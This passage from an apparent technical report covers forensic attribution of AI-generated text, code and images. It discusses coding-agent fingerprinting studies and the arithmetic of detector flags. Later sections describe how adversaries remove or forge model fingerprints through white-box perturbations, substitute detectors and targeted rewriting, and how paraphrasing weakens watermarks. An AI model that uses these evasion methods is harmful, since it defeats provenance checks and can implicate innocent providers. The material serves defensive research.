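The `utm_source` tag in the last row needs more care than the others. Websites use it to record where a visitor came from, and ChatGPT adds it to links it has found. The guide treats the tag as near-certain proof that ChatGPT was involved, but not that it wrote the text, because some editors use chatbots only to find sources for their own sentences. The page's edit history usually shows which happened. The tag's likelihood ratio is therefore very high for "someone used ChatGPT" but much lower for "ChatGPT wrote this paragraph".

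Formatting is even weaker evidence. Chatbots tend to write in Markdown, a simple notation that uses asterisks for bold text, partly because their system prompts tell them to. An earlier version of Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing* quotes detailed Markdown instructions from the November 2024 system prompt of Claude Sonnet 3.5. The asterisks in a pasted answer are a faint trace of a system prompt that the user never saw. They stand out on Wikipedia, which has its own notation, but are weak evidence of AI use on GitHub or Reddit, where people write Markdown by hand.

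Some users leave even more in the text they paste. One Wikipedia edit summary from June 2026 begins with "Claude responded:", and some citations contain unfilled placeholders such as `INSERT_SOURCE_URL_30`. Investigators find similar leftovers in malicious code. These traces expose careless users, since anyone who rereads the text can remove them in seconds.

### Prompts and seeds in image files

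Many programs for running open image generators write the prompt, seed, sampler, number of steps and model name into a text field inside each PNG file. ComfyUI stores the whole chain of processing steps, so that another user can load the picture and run them again. An analyst who finds this field can read the inputs directly and skip the prompt and seed searches described earlier.

The record is also easy to check, because running the named model with the recorded inputs should reproduce the picture. If someone had copied the field from another picture, the regenerated picture would look nothing like the one being checked. A co-author line in a commit has no comparable test.

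Like other metadata, the field is easily lost when someone screenshots or uploads the picture, so its absence is almost no evidence of where the picture came from.

### Five agents and 33,580 pull requests

Without explicit markers, a pull request can be traced to a coding agent only through the agent's habits. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, tested whether those habits identify the agent, using 33,580 pull requests by Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code from the public AIDev collection. Ghaleb reduced each pull request to 41 measurements, such as the length of the commit messages, the number of bullet points in the description, the number of files changed and the hour of submission. A classifier built from decision trees used these measurements to predict which of the five agents wrote each pull request, with an F1 of 97.2%.

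That average weights each agent by its number of pull requests, and Codex supplied 65% of them. If the five agents are weighted equally, the average F1 is about 89%. The classifier did worst on Claude Code, which had only 458 pull requests. It recognised 57% of them and attributed 137 to Devin.

The data contained no pull requests by people, so the study shows how well a classifier can choose among five known agents when one of them is certainly the author. A maintainer who receives a pull request from an ordinary account doesn't know whether one of those agents wrote it. Ghaleb also left the explicit markers in place, so the classifier could use them indirectly.

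### Removing the markers

*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, August 2026) repeated the test on the same pull requests without the markers. Its method turns the title, description, commit messages and added code into lists of numbers, then trains a network to place pull requests by the same agent close together. It assigns a new pull request to the agent whose average position is nearest.

Ghaleb stripped the text in three passes before taking any measurements:

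- The first deleted co-author lines and similar lines, such as "Generated with Claude Code".
- The second deleted links to the tools' own websites and the standard text that vendors insert.
- The third deleted any remaining mention of a tool's name, even where the word meant something else, such as a database cursor.

The table shows the F1 for each agent. The first study used the 41 measurements, and the AgenTag figures come from titles, descriptions and commit messages.

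| Agent | Pull requests | First study | AgenTag, markers kept | AgenTag, markers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,793 | 0.99 | 0.992 | 0.983 |
| Copilot | 4,967 | 0.99 | 0.985 | 0.971 |
| Devin | 4,822 | 0.94 | 0.945 | 0.878 |
| Cursor | 1,540 | 0.85 | 0.832 | 0.739 |
| Claude Code | 458 | 0.67 | 0.717 | 0.446 |
| Weighted average | 33,580 | 0.97 | 0.973 | 0.947 |

Removing every marker lowered AgenTag's weighted F1 by only 0.026. A search for the five tools' names scored 0.652 on text that still contained them, but restoring the names raised AgenTag's score by just 0.004 because it could already identify most of the agents from their writing style.

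Claude Code lost ten times as much as the average, but its higher figure is circular. AIDev identifies Claude Code's pull requests by their co-author line, so all 458 contain it, and a classifier that reads the line only reproduces the label. The lower figure, 0.446, is a better estimate of how recognisable Claude Code's habits are, although it rests on few examples.

The second study also corrected the first one's description of the agents. It found that Codex writes the shortest commit messages, with a median of 35 characters. The first study had found that multi-line messages were the best clue to Codex and concluded that it writes especially detailed ones, but a feature's importance doesn't show whether an agent has more or less of it. The markers added to the confusion, since a co-author line makes a one-line message multi-line. With markers, 55% of Copilot's commit messages and 84%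 of Devin's had more than one line. Without them, 2% and 28% did.

### Descriptions and code

AgenTag identified agents mainly by how they describe their changes. Ghaleb compared the sources of evidence on a more balanced sample, with at most 2,500 pull requests per agent.

| Evidence | F1 |
|---|---|
| Title and description | 0.825 |
| Commit messages | 0.771 |
| Added code | 0.589 |
| 41 measurements | 0.847 |
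| All text and the measurements | 0.909 |
| All text, the measurements and the code | 0.907 |

An F1 of 0.589 is well above guessing, so the agents' code differs somewhat, but it adds nothing once the descriptions are available. Four different ways of representing the code gave similar or worse results. However, the encoders read only the first 4,000 characters of added code and were not trained specifically for the task, so a better encoder might find more.

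Some habits of coding agents are obvious enough for a reviewer to spot. Copilot opened 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan". Claude Code's commit messages had a median length of 231 characters after Ghaleb removed the co-author line, compared with 58 for the agent with the next-longest messages.

Ghaleb then added pull requests labeled as human in AIDev. On balanced samples, AgenTag distinguished them from agents' pull requests with an F1 of 0.89, or 0.85 using only the title and description. The title-and-description version scored 0.81 when it was trained and tested on different repositories, all of which contained both human and agent pull requests.

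Some of the human labels were wrong: of 6,618 pull requests labelled human, 334 (5.0%) openly mentioned an AI tool in a co-author line, link or template. Ghaleb used these mentions to check the classifier, which was not given them. They appeared in 39.1% of the 87 human-labelled pull requests that the classifier scored above 0.9 for agent authorship. The classifier was therefore detecting real agent work, and some of the other high-scoring pull requests probably came from agents too.

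### 7.8 million commits

In practice, it is often hard to tell whether AI wrote a code change. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated. The contributor replied that AI had only completed lines while they typed. The commits carried no agent's signature, so it's unclear from the record who was right.

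To see whether content could settle such cases, Horikawa and colleagues studied 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established repositories, the most recent from August 2026. They labelled the work of five agents (Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google Jules) by account or co-author line, removed those signatures, and trained detectors to tell agents' commits from people's. They left out Codex because they could not identify its commits with their rules. Every test used repositories excluded from training. Agents made 5.9% of the commits in the main test, the same as their share of the full collection.

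The best detector, which weighted each word in the commit message and the changed code by how distinctive it was, had an AUC of 0.859. One that used 32 measurements reached 0.792, and one that used only the number of words in the message, lines changed and files changed reached 0.789. On a sample of 4,000 commits, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol did about as well as the trained detectors when given 16 examples.

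Length explains most of the detectors' success at identifying Claude Code's commits. In a typical repository, Claude Code's median commit message had 73 words and people's had 10. When the researchers compared only commits of similar size from the same repository, month and programming language, the best detector's AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.860 to 0.600. For Copilot it was 0.737. Using the changed code alone, the AUC was 0.533 for Claude Code and 0.545 for Copilot, barely better than guessing.

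Overlooked markers can hide this weakness. In the study, 85.2% of sampled Copilot messages had a co-author line, often crediting a person, compared with 6.0% of human messages. When these lines and the words "Initial plan" were left in, the AUC for Copilot on commits of similar size was 0.907.

### What a flag is worth at the real share

At its chosen threshold, the best detector caught 49.7% of the agents' commits with a precision of 0.332, so two out of three flags pointed at a person's work. The formula for odds gives the strength of a single flag:

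prior odds = 0.059 / 0.941 = 0.063

posterior odds = 0.332 / 0.668 = 0.497

likelihood ratio = 0.497 / 0.063 ≈ 7.9

A flag multiplies the odds that an agent made the commit by about 7.9. In 100,000 commits, agents would have made 5,900 and people 94,100. The detector would correctly flag about 2,930 of the agents' commits and, with a false-positive rate of 6.3%, wrongly flag about 5,900 of the people's. Agents would still have made about 3.3% of the commits without a flag.

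The likelihood ratio stays the same if only the share of agents' commits changes, but the precision does not.

| Share of commits made by agents | Precision of a flag |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7% |
| 5.9% | 33% |
| 20% | 66% |
| 50% | 89% |

Detection studies often use samples that are half AI and half human. On such a sample, this detector would look nearly three times as trustworthy as it is in a real repository, assuming the mix of commits within each group is the same in both settings. On the researchers' sample of 2,000 agent and 2,000 human commits, its likelihood ratio was about 5.2, which corresponds to a precision of 84%.

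The choice of summary measure can be just as misleading. AgenTag reports weighted F1, which was 0.919 for the best detector on the full test. A detector that never flagged anything would have scored about 0.912, because people made 94% of the commits.

Stricter thresholds don't make the method reliable. Among the 1% of commits that the 32-measurement detector scored highest, only 31.6% came from agents. Some of the false alarms may be undisclosed agent work, as the wrongly labelled pull requests in AIDev suggest, but the researchers can't say how that affects the results. They recommend using such scores to decide which commits to review first. Projects that need to know who wrote what should require disclosure, and agent tools should record authorship in signed data that survives later edits.

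### Agents absent from training

New coding agents appear often, so Horikawa and colleagues left one agent at a time out of training, together with every repository in which it appeared. The 32-measurement detector separated the missing agent's commits from human ones with an AUC of 0.702 for Claude Code and 0.706 for Copilot. The word-based detector, the best in the main test, fell to 0.524 and 0.630, apparently because it had learned the vocabulary of particular agents.

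The thresholds transferred even worse. With a threshold chosen on the other agents, the 32-measurement detector caught 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. Agents had made 6.0% of the commits, and the detector's precision was 0.069, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 and provided almost no evidence. Smaller training sets don't explain the drop, because the AUCs barely changed when the researchers gave every experiment the same amount of data.

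Cursor, Devin and Jules looked much easier to detect, with AUCs of 0.893 or more. But there were only 75 commits by Devin and 313 by Jules. The detectors were also trained largely on Claude Code's long messages, so they may simply have picked out other agents that write long messages.

Ghaleb also tested whether AgenTag could detect pull requests from unfamiliar agents. Leaving out each of the five agents in turn gave an average AUC of 0.837. With ten labelled examples, AgenTag could add the new agent to its list, but its average F1 over the five agents was only 0.674. This performance is good enough to flag a pull request for human review, but not to identify the agent that wrote it.

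### How the traces change over time

Horikawa and colleagues also trained a detector on commits from June 2025 and tested it unchanged on commits from each later month. Its AUC for Copilot fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 by August 2026, which would not happen if the detector were simply growing stale.

The more likely cause is the way Copilot's work was merged into the main code. When a maintainer accepts a pull request, GitHub can combine its commits into one and list their messages as bullet points, which makes a long, recognisable message. The share of Copilot messages containing "Initial plan" fell from 26.3% in February 2026 to 8.8% in April and then rose again, and the bullet lists also became less common and then more common. The detector seems to have depended partly on how users merge Copilot's work, which they can change at any time.

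For Claude Code, the unchanged detector's AUC stayed between 0.67 and 0.78, but the detector never caught more than 9.1% of the tool's commits in any month. The detector's precision rose from 0.028 to 0.320 because Claude Code's share of the commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%. Over the same period, the likelihood ratio of a flag fell from roughly 10 to about 4, so a flag became weaker evidence that Claude Code had written the commit.

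Retraining helped in some cases. By August 2026 the word-based detector trained only on June 2025 had an AUC of 0.631 for Claude Code, and the version trained on all months up to July 2026 had 0.801. For Copilot, more training data brought no clear gain.

People's habits also changed between 2020–21 and 2025–26, with longer commit messages and more lines changed per file. The 32-measurement detector had an AUC of 0.841 when the researchers trained it against human commits from 2023–24, and 0.792 against current ones. Using older human commits therefore makes a detector look better than it will be on today's commits.

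Chatbot prose drifts in the same way. The statistician Alex Reinhart told WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* that some of the patterns he had found in ChatGPT's writing had shrunk or disappeared in newer versions. Wikipedia's editors track one such change in how chatbots hedge:

- Around 2023, chatbots often told readers that something was "important to note".
- In 2024 and 2025, they tended to claim that details were not widely documented.
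- Since mid-2026, they have often warned that readers should treat a claim as one thing "rather than" another.

Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing* describes the newest pattern as almost unheard of in chatbot text before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. The same warning in an edit from 2025 is much less likely to come from a chatbot. An analyst therefore needs to know when a text was written before using its style as evidence.

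### Why isolated programs look easier

The classifiers in the previous section identified the model behind a short program about 93–95% of the time, using little more than the code. In real repositories, AgenTag reached an F1 of 0.589 from code alone, and the best commit detector performed close to chance when the commits were of similar size. Several differences between the tests explain the gap.

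The short programs came from benchmarks in which every model solved the same tasks, so any consistent difference between the programs came from the models. In a repository, people give agents different tasks from the ones they do themselves. A detector can therefore end up identifying the kind of task instead of the author, and that clue no longer helps in another repository.

Each benchmark program also had a single author, whereas people often revise an agent's work. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1% of accepted pull requests by Claude Code were changed further, including to fix bugs and to follow the project's conventions.

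A benchmark label identifies one version of a model, while "Cursor" or "Copilot" identifies a tool that can run several models from different companies. Even "Claude Code" covers whichever Claude model the user selected. Commits by the same agent may therefore come from different models, and different agents may run the same model. An agent's instructions and templates shape its commit messages whatever model it runs, which probably helps explain why the messages identify the agent better than the code does.

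The benchmark tests were also easier, since each used a closed set of four or five models in equal numbers and no human-written programs. The commit detectors had to find a 5.9% minority among the work of thousands of human programmers with their own styles. Random guessing is right 20–25% of the time among four or five equally common models but half the time between two classes, so the percentages and AUCs from the two kinds of test can't be compared directly.

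Part of the gap may come from the methods. The benchmark tests used large code models trained specifically for attribution, while AgenTag used ready-made encoders. No study has yet run the same trained classifier on both isolated programs and real commits by the same models, which would separate the effect of the setting from that of the method.

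## Removing and forging traces

Most of the damage to traces described so far was accidental, as when a website recompresses a picture or a maintainer merges an agent's commits. An adaptive adversary damages traces on purpose and may use the detector to find the most damaging change. None of the attacks on DTS-Det and TRIDENT used the detector this way.

### Two goals and three levels of knowledge

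Yao and Juarez (2026), in *Smudged Fingerprints*, define two goals for an adversary. Let F be an attribution method, x a picture whose true source is y, and x′ the altered picture. Removal succeeds if F attributes the altered picture to any other source:

F(x′) ≠ y and d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Forgery succeeds if F attributes it to a source t that the adversary chose in advance:

F(x′) = t and d(x, x′) ≤ ε

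Here d measures the difference between the two pictures, and ε is the largest difference allowed. Without this limit, both goals would be trivial, since an adversary could replace the picture with one that model t really made.

Success depends on what the adversary knows, and Yao and Juarez distinguish three levels:

- With white-box access, the adversary has the whole detector and can calculate how a small change would affect its verdict. This is realistic if the detector's code is public or an insider leaks it.
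- An adversary who knows only the candidates can collect pictures from every generator that the detector chooses among, but has no access to the detector.
- An adversary who knows neither can only apply ordinary edits, such as recompression or slight blurring. Forgery is out of reach at this level, because the adversary has no particular fingerprint to imitate.

The adversary does not need the generator's weights at any level. A University of Edinburgh statement from March 2026 describes the strongest attackers as having full knowledge of the image generator, but "white-box" in the paper refers to knowledge of the detector. An ordinary customer of an image service could therefore carry out any of these attacks.

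### Fourteen methods under attack

Yao and Juarez tested 14 fingerprinting methods, published between 2018 and 2024, on 12 image generators. Six were GANs, three were diffusion models, which remove noise step by step, and three were variational autoencoders, an older design that generates images with a decoder. All 12 made 256 × 256 pixel images of faces, and none of the diffusion models was newer than 2022. Random guessing would identify the correct generator 8.3% of the time.

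The researchers attacked only pictures that a method had attributed correctly. They allowed each colour value to change by at most 0.025, about 6 of 255 brightness steps if the values run from 0 to 1. People could not see the changes. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over five runs. The white-box columns show the most successful of up to three attacks, and the ordinary-edits column shows the most damaging of four.

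| What the method examines | Accuracy without attack (%) | Removal, white-box (%) | Removal, candidates known (%) | Removal, ordinary edits (%) | Forgery, white-box (%) | Forgery, candidates known (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour saturation | 24 | 59 | 13 | 13 | 10 | 2 |
| Pairs of neighbouring values, one colour at a time | 91 | 98 | 85 | 51 | 52 | 11 |
| Pairs of neighbouring values, across colours | 87 | 85 | 85 | 42 | 12 | 10 |
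| Distance from real images, in pixels | 64 | 91 | 2 | 1 | 16 | 0 |
| Noise residuals | 67 | 100 | 10 | 14 | 98 | <1 |
| Strength of each frequency | 81 | 100 | 99 | 94 | 58 | 18 |
| Rate at which fine detail fades | 79 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 26 | 26 |
| Frequencies in small blocks | 95 | 100 | 93 | 81 | 99 | 14 |
| Repetition within residuals | 40 | 100 | 35 | 25 | 100 | 4 |
| Strength and direction of frequencies | 27 | 77 | 15 | 32 | 9 | 3 |
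| Distance from real images, in frequencies | 84 | 31 | 71 | 69 | 3 | 7 |
| Neural network on frequencies | 90 | 91 | 82 | 76 | 18 | 13 |
| Neural network on pixels | 98 | 100 | 78 | 49 | 100 | 6 |
| Distance from real images, in learned features | 88 | 84 | 56 | 35 | 10 | 7 |

With white-box access, removal succeeded more than 80% of the time against 11 of the 14 methods. An adversary who knew only the candidates succeeded more than 50% of the time against nine methods, and ordinary edits alone did so against six. The most fragile method was the one that measures how quickly fine detail fades. It reduces each picture to three numbers, so a single edit may change nearly everything it measures.

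Forgery was harder than removal. With white-box access, it succeeded more than 97% of the time against four methods, but without that access the highest rate was 25.5% and the average over the 14 methods was about 9%. Some of these successes may be luck. A picture that loses its true attribution must be attributed to one of the 11 other generators, so if each were equally likely, it would match a randomly chosen target about 9% of the time. Against the neural network on pixels, removal succeeded 78% of the time and forgery 6%, which is no better than chance.

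The researchers tried six settings for each calculated attack and counted a success if any of them worked. An adversary without the detector could not tell which of the six altered pictures had worked, so the rates for known candidates are probably somewhat too high. But an attack tailored to a particular method would probably do better than the general ones in the study.

The results also varied widely between runs. Slight blurring defeated the neural network on pixels 37% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 55 percentage points across runs. Five runs would give roughly those figures if blurring defeated the network almost every time in two runs and almost never in the other three. Retraining the same detector may therefore change how well it resists everyday processing.

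### The methods that resisted

Two methods largely withstood every attack made without white-box access and still attributed most pictures correctly. One uses noise residuals, the trace borrowed from camera identification. Removal succeeded only 10% of the time when the adversary knew the candidates, and Yao and Juarez infer that structured residuals are hard to erase completely without seeing how the detector uses them. The other is a manifold method, named for the set of all realistic images (the manifold). It measures how far a picture's pixels deviate from the nearest real ones. Pictures from one generator probably deviate in similar ways and form a tight cluster, so a small change to the pixels rarely moves a picture out of it.

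When attackers had white-box access, the same two methods failed 100% and 91% of the time. The methods therefore seem to resist other attacks because it is hard to target a detector without access to it. That resistance would probably weaken once someone published the detector or copied it closely.

The white-box attack on a third method, which measures how far an image's frequencies are from those of real images, probably used a poor imitation of the method's calculations. It achieved only 31% removal, which makes the method look like the most robust against white-box access. But an adversary who knew only the candidates reached 71%, and resizing alone reached 69%. An adversary with white-box access knows more, so it should be able to do at least as well.

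The more accurate methods tended to be less robust. The neural network that analyzed pixels had the highest accuracy, 98%, but white-box attacks almost always succeeded in removing and forging its attributions. The two methods that resisted attackers who lacked white-box access were right only 64% and 67% of the time on unaltered pictures. No method was both accurate and robust at all three levels of attacker knowledge.

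The study did not include newer methods such as RPA. RPA's second version, which was trained on damaged pictures, kept most of its accuracy after compression and blurring, so similar training might reduce the accuracy lost to ordinary edits. Yao and Juarez suggest training detectors on attacked pictures as well.

### Why more candidates make forgery harder

A detector divides all possible pictures into regions, one for each candidate generator. Removing a generator's traces only requires moving a picture across the nearest border, into any other region. Forging a particular generator's traces requires moving the picture into that generator's region, which may be far away.

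With only two candidate sources, an image that leaves one source's region enters the other's, so removal and forgery are the same thing. This applies to detection, where the only answers are real and AI-generated. Each additional candidate makes forgery harder by adding regions where a forged image can land by mistake, but it doesn't move the nearest border of the true source's region further away, so removal stays about as easy. Yao and Juarez propose this explanation but did not vary the number of candidates in their experiments.

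Averaged over all methods, the fingerprints of GANs were easier to remove, while those of diffusion models and variational autoencoders were easier to forge. A possible reason is that a fingerprint far from all the others is easy to remove from an image but hard to forge on images from other generators. The pattern did not hold for every method, so it does not reliably predict a single case.

### Keeping part of the test secret

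Most fingerprinting methods are public, so an adversary can run them or train a substitute that behaves similarly. *SPRINT* (Yao and Juarez, 2025; the method was called AuthPrint in an earlier version) instead makes the test depend on a secret. The verifier, who runs the detector, needs only images from each candidate generator and no help from its provider.

For each generator, the verifier uses a secret key to select 32 of the 196,608 colour values in a 256 × 256 picture. The verifier then trains a network, on that generator's pictures alone, to predict the 32 values from the picture as a whole. The network first condenses the picture into a short summary, which makes it hard to copy the values, so it has to learn how pixels from that generator usually relate to one another. To attribute a picture, the verifier calculates the prediction error for every generator j:

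errorⱼ = (1 / 32) × Σ (predicted value − actual value)²

The sum runs over the 32 secret positions, and the generator with the lowest error is the answer.

An adversary may know everything about SPRINT except the key. There are about 10¹³⁴ ways to choose 32 positions, and a random guess shares 0.005 positions with the true selection on average. A substitute detector built on guessed positions solves a different prediction problem, so changes that defeat it rarely defeat the real detector.

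SPRINT correctly attributed 99.17% of unaltered pictures from the same 12 generators as in the larger study. Adversaries who guessed the secret removed attributions 0.54% of the time and forged them 0.10% of the time, even though the limit on changes was twice as high as before. Attacks using substitute models trained directly on the candidate generators' pictures removed attributions 1.02% of the time and forged them 0.19% of the time. The rate for ordinary edits was at most 1.24%.

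SPRINT also did well on six versions of one GAN that differed only in the amount of training data and how that data was varied. Its accuracy was 98.83%, and the most successful attack, resizing, worked 2.35% of the time. The neural network on pixels was almost as accurate, at 98.42%, but white-box attacks removed and forged its attributions every time. The comparison favours SPRINT, because the adversary had the complete neural network but could only guess at SPRINT's secret.

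Hiding part of an existing method worked much worse. Yao and Juarez hid 31 of the 63 numbers used by the method that measures frequencies in small blocks. The success rate of white-box forgery fell from 99.8% to 14.9%, but attacks using substitutes still removed 92% of attributions. Accuracy on unaltered pictures also fell, from 93.6% to 77.1%.

### The conditions on SPRINT's results

The secret has to stay secret. Yao and Juarez measured what happens as an adversary learns more of the 32 positions:

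| Positions known to the adversary | Removal (%) | Forgery (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 16 | 16.4 | 3.2 |
| 24 | 28.6 | 5.5 |
| 32 | 68.9 | 36.9 |

Leaking a few of the secret positions does little harm, but leaking half of them makes removal 30 times as successful. Even in the last row, the adversary had to train a substitute network, and one who also stole the verifier's own networks would probably do better. The positions all derive from one master key, so leaking that key compromises the attribution of every generator.

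The adversary must also be unable to query the detector. None of the attacks involved submitting an altered picture, seeing the verdict and trying again. A public website where anyone can check a picture would allow that, so the published success rates don't apply to such a site. SPRINT suits an auditor who keeps the detector in-house and reports only a final result.

SPRINT requires every candidate generator to be enrolled in advance, with its own trained network. If the true source is missing from the list, the closed-set version still attributes the image to one of the listed generators. Yao and Juarez recommend SPRINT for a known group of models, not for arbitrary images from the internet. All the tests used faces, so SPRINT's accuracy on other subjects is unknown.

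A second version of SPRINT tests only whether a picture is consistent with one claimed source. The verifier trains a single network and sets the threshold using pictures from that source alone. On the six similar GAN versions, the average AUC was 99.3%. A threshold that accepted 95% of pictures from the claimed source also accepted 2.2% of pictures from the other five, a likelihood ratio of about 43. An auditor could use this test to check whether a provider has replaced an approved model with a cheaper, similar one. The researchers did not test attacks on this version.

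Secrecy also makes the result harder to challenge. An accused provider can't repeat the test without the key, and a verifier who discloses the key has to choose a new one and retrain the networks before using SPRINT again.

### Rewritten text

Text can't be changed invisibly the way a pixel can, so researchers usually require that a rewritten text keep its meaning. Paraphrasing entire answers only moderately lowered the accuracy of the eight-model classifier described earlier. In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (September 2026), Yuan, Chen and colleagues found larger drops in accuracy on summaries.

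Gemini, Claude, Grok and GPT summarised the same news stories, research papers, chat conversations and how-to articles. Classifiers choosing among the four models correctly identified which one wrote 85.9% of the unaltered summaries. The researchers then ran the summaries through rewriting programs that ranged from general paraphrasers to one built for forgery. None of the programs had access to the classifiers.

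Depending on the program, the classifiers attributed 61–86% of the rewritten summaries to a model other than the true source, and 20–61% to the model the adversary had chosen. The weakest program did no better than chance at forging the chosen model's fingerprint. The classifiers misattributed 61.3% of its summaries and attributed 20.4% to the chosen model, the share expected if the misattributed summaries were spread evenly over the three other models. General rewriting therefore removes a fingerprint without forging another. The strongest program reached its target 60.8% of the time, against about 29% by chance, and preserved the content about as well as most of the other programs.

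The success of forgery also depended on the model being imitated. The strongest program made summaries pass as Claude's 39.7% of the time on average, compared with 64–70% for the other three models. Its success rate when imitating Claude ranged from 5% on research papers to 70% on news.

This study also gave the classifiers a fifth candidate. On news summaries, the strongest program's success rate stayed at 70% when the fifth candidate was human writing, but fell to 48% when it was Alibaba's Qwen and 41% when it was Google's open model Gemma. The program ran on a small Gemma model, so its rewrites probably carried some of Gemma's traces. Adding a candidate thus made forgery harder only when that candidate was a plausible source of the rewritten text.

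The protection did not last once the program was trained further. It then made Gemma's summaries pass as a chosen commercial model's 68% of the time, even though "Gemma" was still one of the labels the classifiers could assign.

These results make an attribution much weaker evidence if someone may have tried to forge it. On unaltered summaries, an attribution to Claude has a likelihood ratio of about 18 if errors are spread evenly over the other models (85.9 / 4.7). The ratio is about 1.4 (85.9 / 60.8) if the alternative is that another model wrote the summary and a forger used the strongest program to imitate the attributed model. Training and testing used the same kinds of documents and the same prompt, so a real forger with less information might do worse.

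### Rewriting and detection

Paraphrasing does much less damage to detection than to attribution. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) tested three detectors on text by three older open models, including Llama-3-8B. Running the text through a paraphrasing program lowered the detectors' scores by 0.3 to 5.2 points, from starting scores of 92–98. IPAD's text-comparing version also held up well on paraphrased essays.

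The difference makes sense, because a model that paraphrases a text replaces one machine's style with another's, so the traces of the original model fade while the general signs of machine writing remain. Someone who wants a text to pass as human has to remove those general signs too, and the tests here did not target them. Yao and Juarez similarly expect that an altered picture may lose its connection to one generator and still be recognisable as AI-generated.

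Paraphrasing also weakens deliberate watermarks. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a watermark for mixture-of-experts language models, which use only some of their specialised parts to process each token. After a different model paraphrased the text, the detector caught 34.9% of watermarked texts from OLMoE and 57.0% from DeepSeek. It flagged at most 1.1% of paraphrased texts without the watermark. A flag therefore still had a likelihood ratio of at least 32 for OLMoE and 52 for DeepSeek, but the absence of a flag was weak evidence that a text came from elsewhere. The test did not cover forging the watermark.

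### Reformatted and renamed code

Programmers routinely use tools that strip comments, shorten names and remove spacing, usually to make programs smaller. These tools also erase many of the clues that a classifier uses, although they are not designed to hide a program's origin. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on 50,000 programs by 20 language models, including GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. The table shows the accuracy of the paper's own classifier.

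| Version of the programs | Five GPT models (%) | All 20 models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.8 | 86.0 |
| Names shortened automatically | 90.0 | 83.6 |
| Scrambled, then partly restored | 89.9 | 79.9 |
| Guessing | 20.0 | 5.0 |

Removing only comments and spacing gave nearly the same accuracy as shortening the names. Accuracy fell only slightly in all these cases, which the researchers attribute to the way data moves through a program, since renaming doesn't change it. The median similarity in data flow was about 0.40 for programs by the same model and 0.19 for programs by different models. Bisztray and colleagues found that simple counts of program structure barely helped their classifiers, so the surviving evidence is probably more detailed than features such as loop depth.

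The results are a best case for the analyst. The researchers appear to have trained a separate classifier on each version of the programs, so the analyst would have to know how someone had processed the code. Every model solved each of the 250 tasks ten times, but the classifiers seem to have relied little on a model's usual solution to a task, since accuracy fell by only 1–2% on 500 programs for new tasks.

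Comments matter more as the number of candidates grows. Without comments, Bisztray and colleagues' general-purpose classifier lost 3.1 points with two candidates and more than twice as many with five.

*Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* (2026) cites earlier work on human programmers in which deliberately disguising code, through edits that didn't change its behaviour, could make attribution accuracy collapse. Tihanyi and colleagues did not test imitation of another model's style, but list it as a risk for future research. Faking a coding agent's co-author line in a repository is much simpler than imitating a model's style.

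### Missed cases and false accusations

Removal and forgery harm different people. If someone successfully removes the traces, an investigator misses the case, and whoever misused the model may escape. Successful forgery instead implicates a provider whose model did not produce the content. The University of Edinburgh statement warns that forged fingerprints could lead people to blame legitimate companies for harmful images.

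The pixel-based neural network shows how much each attack weakens the evidence. Suppose it chooses among the 12 candidate models from the experiment, and an investigator suspects model A. The table gives approximate likelihood ratios, assuming errors are spread evenly over the wrong models. The first row assumes that if another model made the picture, someone tried to make it look like A's. The second assumes that if A made the picture, someone tried to remove the fingerprint.

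| Verdict | No attack | Attack, candidates known | Attack, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A made it": ratio in favour of A | 700 | 17 | 1 |
| "Another model made it": ratio against A | 65 | 1.3 | 1 |

If all 12 models were equally likely beforehand and nobody interfered, the verdict "A made it" raises the probability that A made it from 8% to 98%. The probability rises only to about 61% if a forger knew the candidates, and stays at 8% if the forger had white-box access. The second row shows the effect of removal. A verdict that names another model normally comes close to ruling out A, but after a removal attempt it provides almost no evidence about whether A made it.

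In closed-set attribution, removing traces can also harm innocent providers, because the detector must still attribute each picture to one of the known generators. If an adversary altered 1,000 pictures from one generator and removed the correct attribution from 78% of them, the detector would attribute 780 pictures to the other 11 generators, an average of about 71 each. Yao and Juarez expect such wrong attributions to have low confidence, so a method that can answer "none of these" would avoid some of them, though the open-set tests of RPA suggest that it would not avoid all of them.

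The possibility of forgery also makes honest investigators' work harder, because a provider whose model made a harmful picture can claim that someone forged the fingerprint. An analyst can answer this only by showing how difficult the forgery would have been, which depends on who had access to the detector. Many research groups publish their code, which helps other researchers check their results but also gives adversaries white-box access.

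Yao and Juarez recommend relying on a watermark when a picture has one and on fingerprints when it does not. They also suggest studying whether attacks leave their own traces. If they do, an analyst could flag an altered picture for closer inspection even when its source can no longer be recovered. Juarez argues in the university's statement that "any accountability tool will itself become a target for attack".

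## Attributing misuse to a particular model

An accusation of misuse combines several claims. Suppose the harbour picture falsely shows a ferry on fire, and a newspaper wants to know who is responsible. It has to trace the picture to a model, identify who was running the model, and find the account used with that operator and the person behind it.

### From a file to a person

Attributing content to a closed commercial model nearly identifies the operator, because the developer usually runs the model itself. However, other companies also build services on the same model, with their own system prompts and customers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can run it on their own hardware, and even a perfect attribution to the model gives no information about who ran it.

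| Step | Evidence that bears on it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| File to model family | Decoder marks, texture, word choice | The version, and whether someone fine-tuned it |
| Family to exact version | Reconstruction with the candidate's weights, a co-author line, signed metadata | Whether someone altered the weights or faked the record |
| Model to operator | Leftover codes such as `turn0search0`, similarity to a known system prompt | Which customer made the request |
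| Operator to account | Provider logs, marks that differ for each user | Who was using the account |
| Account to person | Payment and connection records, other evidence from outside the file | Whether the act broke a rule |

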